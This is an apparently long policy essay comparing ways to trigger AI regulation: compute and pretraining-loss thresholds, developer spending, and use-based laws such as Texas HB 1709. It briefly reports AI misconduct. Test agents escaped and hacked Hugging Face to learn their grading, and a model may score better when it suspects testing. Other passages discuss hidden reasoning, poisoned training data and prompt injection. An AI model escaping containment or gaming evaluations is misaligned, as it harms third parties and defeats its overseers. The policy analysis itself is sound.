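In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would agree on common limits and not exceed one until they could better understand and monitor their models. He meant this as a way to pace development, but a legislature could also use loss as a trigger for regulation.

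Loss is the average of −ln p over a text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one in four, its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Developers often quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 4 in this example. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the unseen text OpenAI used was code it had kept out of the training data.

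Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a better pretraining algorithm, even if compute stays the same. It also reaches a ceiling more slowly than most benchmarks, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan's objection is that loss does not register what happens in reinforcement learning. He compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

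| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only losses from the same company are comparable. Within OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR, an organisation that tests frontier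 models, estimates that OpenAI's loss fell four to ten times faster in 2026 than in 2022–2025, without a matching acceleration in capability.

Loss is also easy to manipulate, much more so than compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to make it look worse without weakening the finished model, such as changing the training schedule near the end of pretraining. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer would give up almost nothing by doing this.

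Kaplan adds that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, where a model can learn bad habits from a flaw in one of thousands of practice tasks. As preliminary evidence, he compares four recent Claude models that went through similar later training. On an automated test for misaligned behaviour, the smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67 (lower is better). But the largest was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. Kaplan also acknowledges that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes their reasoning harder to monitor.

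### Compute as a rough filter

Compute still matters. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and Anthropic's spending on it has been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most on compute, and notes that compute is comparable across companies. Both points fit its role as a first filter, because a regulator choosing which models to examine needs a rough ranking more than an exact measure of ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this filter much as Heim and Koessler do.

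Nesov suggests why 10^26 FLOP might still be close to the right threshold. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods discovered since make training three times as efficient, a developer using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. These numbers are guesses, but they show why it matters whether the models that worry legislators are among Anthropic's "most" or among the exceptions.

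A legislature could lower the threshold. The EU already uses 10^25, and Anthropic has called for the same figure in the United States since June 2026. This would cover many of the efficient models, along with a large number of older and weaker ones. How serious a problem that is depends on the duty the threshold triggers. A hundred extra notifications a year are manageable, but that many extra independent audits might not be.

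The threshold could instead be relative, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. In Epoch AI's median forecast, only about 11 notable models a year would meet that threshold in 2030. But it would do little to capture efficient models. If GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be nearly 10^26 FLOP, and many of the Claude models in Anthropic's disclosure would probably still fall below it.

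Measures of capability would catch those models, but these measures have also become less straightforward. AISI's results show that a score can depend heavily on the token budget, so a law would have to specify how many tokens a model must be given before a failed test counts as reassuring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Kaplan would combine several measures: loss as an early warning, a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. This would give a fuller picture than compute does, but it requires far more access and expertise.

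Even as a first filter, a compute threshold needs regular updating. If a legislature revised its threshold every two years and efficiency grew sixfold a year, the threshold would be too high by a factor of 36 just before each revision. If efficiency grew 1.8-fold a year, the factor would be about three.

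## What is the case for regulating the developer, and what does it miss?

Somebody has to measure a model to apply a threshold for compute, loss or test scores. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that regulators look at the developer's accounts instead. They argue first that some dangers would not show up in any measurement of a single model.

### Risks that come from the company

Rules about AI models can miss failures in how a developer runs its business. Suppose a developer finds a much better way to train models but guards the method badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds a powerful model of its own. The developer's models may have passed every test, so rules about those models would not have prevented the theft. Nor would such rules help if a company vets its staff poorly and hires a saboteur, or secretly abolishes the internal body that was supposed to catch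 such failures. A legislature could try to regulate dangerous training methods directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that describing the methods precisely might reveal them.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one example, a developer has a very capable agent that knows nothing about secret research on biological weapons, and a much weaker model that knows about this research. Testing each separately might reveal little wrong, yet someone with access to both could combine the skill of one with the knowledge of the other. A developer might also use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the staff, software and other models involved. And if a developer lets a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) help train the next model or monitor the company's computer security, the damage won't be limited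 to the first model.

These examples make a good case for company-wide duties but a weaker one for a company-level trigger. California's SB 53 already requires safeguards for internal governance and unreleased models, even though its trigger is based partly on training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine a model trigger with company-wide duties, and think this might be a sensible intermediate step.

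They argue that the trigger should change as well, because companies change more slowly than models. They counted five to ten American firms at the frontier, a list that a legislator without technical training can follow. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. A trigger based on company spending would still have covered o1-mini because OpenAI made it.

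A dollar threshold also needs updating because developers' spending changes, even though the list of companies may be fairly stable. A $1 billion threshold would probably have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it was already a leading developer. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent about ten times that amount on compute and infrastructure. Legislators do, however, have plenty of practice updating dollar amounts.

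### No need to define a new model

If a law requires a safety report for each new model, someone has to decide what counts as new. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to new software. Requiring a report after every small change would be pointless, but a looser rule might miss an important one. The boundary is even less clear when developers keep training a model between releases.

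Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer should instead report regularly on everything it is training, storing or deploying. It would disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious added risk, whether or not anyone called the result a new model.

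Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier, uses a model internally for four months before releasing it. Suppose its engineers connect the model to new tools in June and find that it can now break into computer networks. A duty that begins at release would not apply yet. Under periodic reporting, Alder would have to disclose the discovery in its next report, and perhaps immediately. Somebody must still judge what counts as "major", but the argument would be about how dangerous the change was, which is more useful to debate than whether the June version was a separate model.

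### Banks and drugs

American law regulates many banks and insurers as firms, with requirements that often depend on their size, while drug law starts from the individual product. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, for two reasons. Financial products change quickly, whereas drug development is slow and changes little from year to year. A bank's carelessness can also make a safe product risky overnight, but a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does later.

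The comparison works well for a model that a developer runs on its own servers. The developer can change the model, weaken its filters or stop watching for misuse at any time. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on. An attacker who hid malicious instructions in web pages the system reads could disrupt many of those businesses at once, even if the model had no unusually dangerous abilities.

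The case for regulating the developer is weaker for models with open weights. Once a developer has published a model, better management at the company cannot make the copies safer. The model is then more like a pill, except that users can modify it. Drug regulation is also closer to regulating the developer than it seems, since drug regulators inspect factories and collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale.

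An asset threshold for banks also measures risk more directly than a research-spending threshold does for AI developers. The failure of a bank with more assets harms more people, but a large research budget only suggests that a developer may be building something dangerous. A closer equivalent of a bank's assets is the number of people and businesses that rely on a developer's systems, which revenue probably reflects better than research spending does. Bank supervisors can also require a bank to hold a set amount of capital against losses, but nobody has found a comparable number for AI safety.

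### Spending and revenue as triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work on advanced models that are trained on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at a human level or better. The definition leaves out narrow systems, such as software that only processes insurance claims. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration and say a legislature could count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

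Revenue is easier to check, because companies already calculate it for tax and investors. But it measures sales, and a developer can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. The previous year's revenue can also be badly out of date. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, at $16.3 billion. A developer growing that fast could have revenue of $400 million one year and $5.4 billion the next. A $500 million trigger based on the previous year's revenue would not apply until the third year. Counting planned spending avoids this delay, but the regulator then depends on the company's own plans.

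Four real companies show how the triggers differ. The revenue test here is $500 million, SB 53's figure, without that law's compute condition.

Anthropic would meet both tests. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* puts the company's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion and its spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion. Some of that compute served customers, but if 14% of the spending counted as research, Anthropic would pass $1 billion before adding researchers' salaries.

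Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, according to press reports. It had no product on sale, so a revenue test would miss it. The company does not publish accounts, but if it spent that money evenly over three years, its annual spending would be almost exactly at the $1 billion threshold, and a slightly faster pace would put it over.

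China's DeepSeek would probably have failed both tests in early 2025. The company put its theoretical revenue at about $562,000 a day, or $205 million a year, and said its actual revenue was much lower. At the prices it reported, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5 million, excluding research and hardware, so $1 billion would have paid for nearly 190 such runs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost $1.6 billion, or $400 million a year if spread over four years. DeepSeek may have passed one of the tests since these figures were published.

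Walmart, which has built language models for retail, had revenue of $681 billion in the year to January 2025, more than a thousand times the threshold in the revenue test. But it probably spends far less than $1 billion on general-purpose AI, and models built only for retail would not count.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Annual spending on general-purpose AI research | Above $500 million in revenue? | Above $1 billion in research spending? |
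|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion (2025) | A share of $7.33 billion in compute and infrastructure, plus salaries (2025) | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Safe Superintelligence | None known | Perhaps $1 billion, a guess from funds raised | No | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek | Below $205 million (early 2025) | Perhaps $400 million for servers, plus other costs (estimate) | Probably not | Probably not |
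| Walmart | $681 billion (year to January 2025) | Unpublished, probably small | Yes | Almost certainly not |

Research spending is a better test than revenue of who is developing frontier AI, since it excludes Walmart and might include Safe Superintelligence. Its weakness is that companies partly define for themselves what counts as research. The same chips can train models and serve customers, and a developer near the threshold would want to count as much chip time as possible as customer service. Adding a compute condition to the revenue test, as SB 53 does, would exclude Walmart but would not cover Safe Superintelligence.

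### What the California Report concluded

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because they can miss small but influential developers and cover large companies in other industries that do little AI work. Its main example of a small but influential developer was DeepSeek, but it also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by ordinary measures such as headcount. This is less true of Anthropic now, which had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. A threshold of 1,000 employees would cover Anthropic, but it would also cover many large companies that do little AI work.

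The report compares four kinds of threshold, based on properties of the developer, such as headcount; the cost of building a model, including compute; properties of the model, such as test results; or the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. It finds test results and impact promising for safety policy but hard to use, because few evaluations are trustworthy enough and developers may not know who uses an open model. It recommends using compute only as a first filter. It also recommends that the law allow regulators to replace a measure as well as change the threshold's value.

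The report's objection to company thresholds applies only to customary measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and a test based on spending on general-purpose AI is designed around those specifics. The report starts from the principle that a threshold should fit the purpose of the law. Tests of a dangerous ability fit best when the purpose is to discourage its misuse, but a company-level threshold fits well when the purpose is to make developers vet their staff and protect their research secrets.

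The report raises a practical problem with the spending trigger, which is that outsiders may not be able to verify whether a company meets it. It cites an earlier New York rule on AI as a warning that companies may conclude a law does not apply to them if they alone make that decision. A private developer could do the same by classifying its research spending in its own favor, unless a regulator could inspect its books. The report also has the stronger argument on DeepSeek, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger solves the problem of large companies that do little AI work, but not that of capable developers with small budgets.

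### From disclosure to licensing

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without committing to particular ones, partly because they may disagree with each other about them. A light law would require a developer to disclose how it trains and tests models, guards against insider threats and monitors important internal uses. A stricter law could require it to adopt procedures for managing new kinds of risk, and then to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or to bring in independent auditors before especially risky decisions.

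The strictest version would resemble the regulation of nuclear power. A nuclear plant needs an operating licence for its site, and the government inspects it continuously, screens its staff and requires formal training for its operators. Similarly, an AI developer could need permission to operate at all.

Wrongly covering a company does more harm when the law imposes heavier duties. If a company is wrongly covered by a $1 billion spending threshold and only has to publish a report, it loses some staff time. Under a licensing law, it might have to stop work while it waits for approval. A legislature could therefore use a low spending threshold for disclosure and a much higher one, or a second test, for anything like a licence.

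### Accounting for compute and automated research

Several proposals in 2026 would add more specific reporting to the light end of this range. Companies would regularly provide figures on how they use their computing power and how much of their AI research is done by AI. Both are facts about a company, so reporting them doesn't require anyone to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes accounts of a company's computing that start with a log of every job run on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, who started the job and, for research, the code and data involved. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, then sorts the jobs by purpose, using AI and human reviewers. Work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research even if it also helps safety. The company publishes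 the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

In Dean and Larsen's made-up example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers whose exchanges the company later uses for training, so Dean and Larsen add it to the capabilities total. Misuse filters take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. Records like these would also help settle how much of a developer's compute bill counts as research under a spending trigger.

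*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an auditor would need to verify that the jobs match the published categories and that the company has no other computers in use. The second check may be harder, since a developer could rent machines elsewhere or have a partner run its experiments. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined cheater could defeat their basic method, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. They would start by putting the figures in a company's SB 53 safety framework, and later put them in financial disclosures, where false statements carry real liability. Deciding what counts as capabilities work is also a problem. Westover and Sheffield observe that the simplest definition that is hard to game would count everything an AI company does, but it would give the company no credit for moving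 compute to safety research.

Anthropic has published some company-wide figures voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used only about 12% of the company's research compute in one week of July, and safety work about 6%. A law that required companies to report "the share of research done by AI" would therefore have to specify whether it meant the share of work or the share of compute. Otherwise, companies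 would choose which to report.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose other company-level measures, including how researchers spend their time and the share of the research budget spent on capital, such as chips, instead of people. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers or just that chips have become more expensive, so one number would not be enough. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that, for now, the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

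The best example so far of an outsider checking such claims is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers studied internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Testing a single finished model could not have produced that finding.

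Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. Company-wide transparency is difficult because the facts that would best show how quickly a developer is advancing may also be trade secrets, and publishing them could speed up its rivals. A law could require developers to give the full evidence to a regulator and a shorter version to the public, though the regulator would have to keep the full version secret.

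Securities law, which also regulates companies, has already made some of this information public. Anthropic had to file a prospectus because it wants to sell shares to the public. In an amended version from November 2026, the company warns that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A developer that stays private does not have to publish a prospectus.

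Some proposals go beyond disclosure. In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates rapidly. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) considers the alternative of barring developers from using a model for AI research until it is some months old. It rates caps as equally good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. IFP, a Washington think tank, would wait until automated research crossed a danger threshold, then encourage companies to move compute and staff to other work, such as new applications. All of these limits depend on records of what the company's computers are doing.

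### Splitting companies and protecting incumbents

A developer might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among several companies, each spending just under $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic in other fields. Banking regulators use common-control tests, which treat companies as connected if the same owner controls them, and labour law has a similar test for businesses that operate as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that an attempt to split one would be obvious.

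That answers the simplest version of the objection. It would be harder to deal with a looser arrangement, such as one in which a cloud company runs experiments for an independent laboratory in exchange for access to its models. Neither company would control the other, and each might describe its spending differently. A legislature could count research that others carry out on a developer's behalf, but it would have to write that into the definition.

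Another worry is that regulation protects the companies that can afford to comply. A high spending threshold has an advantage over most rules here because it places the cost on the largest developers and exempts start-ups. It could still discourage a growing company from crossing the threshold, or encourage it to sell itself to a larger one. The effect on competition depends on what the regulation requires. A company that can spend $1 billion a year on research can afford to write a safety report, but a slow licensing process could hold back a new competitor just as it became a serious threat to the incumbents.

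### Dangerous models from smaller developers

The hardest objection to answer is that a company below the regulatory threshold, or outside the country, might build a dangerous model. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, matching a model that costs $160 million to train today would cost less than $5 million in two years. Even if a US law covered DeepSeek, regulators would have little power to inspect its offices in China, and once its weights are public, fining the company would not remove the copies.

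Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still need special oversight, because the newest risks, such as skilful deception by autonomous agents, are likely to appear at those developers first. This is a good reason to have a law for large developers, but it does not show that such a law is enough. They admit this and say they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

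If few enough smaller firms were building such systems, a second company-based law might cover them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence.

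## What is the case for regulating uses, and what does it miss?

A law on uses applies no matter who built the model. If a bank ranks job applicants with a model from a start-up or from China's DeepSeek, it has the same duties as if it had bought the model from Alder, the hypothetical company from earlier. The law therefore also covers uses of models from capable developers that stay below a spending threshold, at least when organisations use those models openly.

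### Why the setting matters

The same model can draft a poem and screen job applicants, and a mistake matters far more in hiring. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) think lawmakers should set limits use by use, because some uses can tolerate more variation in a model's answers than others. Their example is DBOT, a group of AI agents they built to value companies the way their colleague Aswath Damodaran does. Damodaran gives the same answer each time unless there is new information, while DBOT's answers vary, with about two-thirds falling within roughly 7% of the average. Dhar and Sedoc would trust it much less if that range were 30%, but someone designing a house might welcome the variety. Under use-by-use rules, financial tools might have to disclose how much their results vary, and AI companions might have to check users' ages.

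Regulators also already know many of these settings. An essay in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which limits how AI tools in health care may handle patient data even though Congress passed it long before such tools were common.

Supporters also want to leave research free. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argued that if creators of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could build them. He would regulate applications in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, but has no separate rules for making hammers. The comparison is weaker for AI agents, which can act without a person directing each action.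 Manufacturers can also be liable for injuries caused by a badly made hammer.

### Settings, practices and conduct

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The media call all of them "AI legislation", whether they deal with deepfakes or rogue AI systems. "Use-based regulation" is a similarly loose label, for three kinds of law:

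- Rules on high-stakes settings allow a use but attach duties to it, as the EU does for its list of high-risk uses.
- Bans on practices forbid a particular use. For example, the EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Laws on conduct forbid acts such as fraud or theft, whatever tool the offender uses.

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, argued for laws on conduct in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024). In OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o, a researcher turned on his phone's camera and the model guessed his mood. Ball asked whether this ability made ChatGPT unlawful in European schools and workplaces. He saw no obvious reason to forbid software from reading someone's face, since a person may lawfully do so.

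The ban probably has a narrower effect than Ball feared. A teacher who used ChatGPT to read a pupil's mood might break the law, but that would not make every other use of ChatGPT in the school unlawful. There is also reason to treat software differently from people, because it can watch every worker's face all day, which no manager could do. Still, Ball's distinction is useful because much of the advocacy for "regulating use" is really about conduct. The hammer comparison, for instance, supports punishing wrongdoers, but not making a bank write an impact assessment.

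Ball was responding to Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher who had argued that rules on uses often reach much further than rules on the technology. A commenter who appears to be Hammond replied below the post that the emotion ban proved this. The commenter added that laws on conduct might be better than rules on uses, but that this was no argument against using compute to choose which developers to oversee. This seems right, since a country can punish fraud and also require frontier developers to test their models.

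Existing laws can also have gaps. HIPAA covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not a chatbot company whose customers describe their symptoms. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare reliance on laws written for other industries to programmers' shortcuts, which save time at first but make later work harder. They want Congress to rework the rules and create a new expert agency.

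### The Texas bill and the job advertisement

Critics of rules on AI in high-stakes settings often object that they burden ordinary businesses. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or HB 1709, is a good test of that objection. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, introduced it just before Christmas 2024, mainly to prevent discrimination (Fortune, 2025).

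The bill defines a "consequential decision" as one with a "material, legal, or similarly significant" effect on a consumer's access to any of 13 things, including jobs, housing and insurance, or on the cost or terms of those things. An AI system is high-risk if it is a "substantial factor" in such a decision. A company that deployed a high-risk system would have had to assess the system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and to have a policy for managing the risk of discrimination.

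Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the ad, which affects who can apply, so the business might have to write an impact assessment and a risk plan. It might face the same duties if it used a chatbot to draft the job description. They worry that such duties would deter some companies from using AI and lead others to leave every decision about it to senior managers. New general-purpose technologies tend to bring more benefit when many people can experiment with them.

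The bill's text weakens this example. It exempts small businesses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, so the employer would have to be larger. To be a substantial factor, a system must be considered in the decision, be likely to change the outcome and count for more than any other factor. A chatbot that suggests wording for an advertisement would rarely meet that test in a hiring decision. The bill's definition of "consumer" also excludes anyone acting in an employment context, which might exclude job applicants altogether.

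But the bill doesn't rule the example out. If the relevant decision is who sees the advertisement, the platform's algorithm may well be the most important factor. A court might also hesitate to exclude applicants when the bill expressly lists employment among the consequential decisions. The bill exempts some chatbots, along with tools such as spreadsheets, but the exemption ends if the tool becomes a substantial factor in a consequential decision, which is when an employer would need the exemption. Courts would also have had to interpret the law broadly. A larger employer would still need a lawyer to find out where it stood, though it would probably be safe with the chatbot and might be safe with the advertisement, since the platform is arguably the one deploying the algorithm.

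Defenders of such a law can reply that the duties are manageable even when they apply. Under HB 1709, one assessment could cover several comparable systems, and a company could reuse one it had written for another law. The company had to include only what it reasonably knew, and the developer had to supply the necessary documents. The attorney general had to give a company 30 days to fix a problem before suing. After that, most fines ranged from $50,000 to $100,000 for each violation.

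Narrower drafting would remove most of the uncertainty. The table assumes that the employer is too large for the small-business exemption and, for the first two rows, that applicants count as consumers.

| Wording | Tool that ranks applicants | Algorithm that shows a job advertisement | Chatbot that drafts the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft of the Texas bill: a "contributing factor" in the decision | Covered | Probably covered | Possibly covered |
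| HB 1709 as filed: counts for more than any other factor | Covered if the ranking counts most | Possibly covered | Probably not covered |
| A law limited to tools that score, rank or reject individual applicants | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| HB 149, the law Texas enacted | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Narrow wording can also create loopholes. Under HB 1709 as filed, an employer could say that its interviews counted for more than the software's ranking, even if the software had already rejected most of the applicants.

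Texas eventually dropped the whole category of high-risk systems. According to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, Capriglione refiled the bill in March 2025 as HB 149, which deals mostly with government use of AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the governor signed it that June and that it took effect in January 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the law's definition of "consumer" as excluding employment and commercial uses. On that reading, the law protects the employer with the job advertisement, but it also leaves out the bank that ranks applicants with Alder's model.

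### What is known about costs and benefits

HB 1709 never took effect, so nobody can measure what it would have cost. New York City's narrower law on hiring software, Local Law 144, provides some evidence on how such rules work. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the software.

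Few employers seem to have done so. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of hiring software, cites a check of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used software it covers. Others may have wrongly concluded that the law did not apply to them, the danger that *The California Report* warned about.

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints.

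Even a completed audit may miss discrimination. *Applied and Filtered* examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired. An audit that compared only these totals would find no significant difference, but comparing men and women at each stage of the process revealed five disparities. Women were shortlisted at about 79% of the men's rate for mid-salary jobs and about 76% for full-time jobs. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The Barcelona agency isn't subject to New York's law, so the study shows what such an audit could miss but doesn't measure how often audits in New York miss it.

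None of this work measures whether hiring became fairer after New York's law took effect. There also appears to be no good measurement from 2025 or 2026 of what companies spend to comply with rules on uses. These rules are plausibly more burdensome than rules on developers because they cover many more companies, but that claim is based mostly on reading the laws.

### Faults fixed in training and harm before release

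Rules on uses have more trouble with frontier risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that some dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving people, may already be in a model when a customer receives it. The bank could check for ordinary inconsistency by ranking the same applicants a hundred times and comparing the results. But it would probably miss a fault that appears only after a rare event, for example because somebody planted malicious text in the training data. Duties on the user also make little sense if the danger is that the model will defraud or blackmail the user.

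Harm can also happen before anyone outside the developer uses the model. In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when hundreds of them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that OpenAI had not released the models, and that its researchers had left the agents unmonitored with plenty of time and computing power to escape.

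HB 1709 would not have helped, even if Texas had extended it to cyberattacks, because it barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties over systems isolated from customers before deployment. A legislature could instead treat a developer's own experiments as a use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule on uses could cover a developer that trades on financial markets with its own model. But a rule on running autonomous agents in AI research would apply mainly to a few developers and govern their internal work, so it would be very close to regulating the developers themselves.

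The Hugging Face attack changed the minds of some people who favour dealing with risks further downstream. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still see the attack mainly as a security failure that known methods would have prevented. MacCarthy and Beier are less reassured, because a more capable model might escape even the best containment available. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI experiments.

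### Criminals and unforeseen uses

Fraudsters will not comply with a requirement to write an impact assessment. Laws on conduct do apply to them, but usually after the harm has occurred. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law dealt only with misuse, the police would have to respond to each case, while the developer might have no duty to prevent further frauds. Ball thinks it would be unjust for taxpayers to bear the whole cost.

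Any law that lists uses in advance has trouble with uses that nobody foresaw. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators, most of whom know little about AI, can predict what increasingly general models will do. They add that rules on today's uses can write current assumptions into law and so forbid better ways of working.

Tests before release have the same weakness, because a regulator may not be able to predict what a system would do with a tool that did not exist when it was tested (Fortune, 2026). The Fortune essay recommends continuous evaluation in the real world, much as the law governs driving and medicine. Laws on conduct cope best with new uses, because they still apply when someone commits fraud, for example, by a new method. But many crimes require intent, and OpenAI presumably did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

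### Liability, monitoring and defence

One reply is to make developers liable for harm. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. Liability would give developers a reason to find faults that their customers cannot see, without a regulator having to specify how.

The argument is strongest when a developer's own agents cause the damage, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Howard's objection that a creator cannot control its users does not apply there, because there was no outside user. It is harder to say how far a developer should be liable for a customer's crimes. Ball suggests that government-authorised private bodies could certify developers that meet a high standard of care, and that certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by customers.

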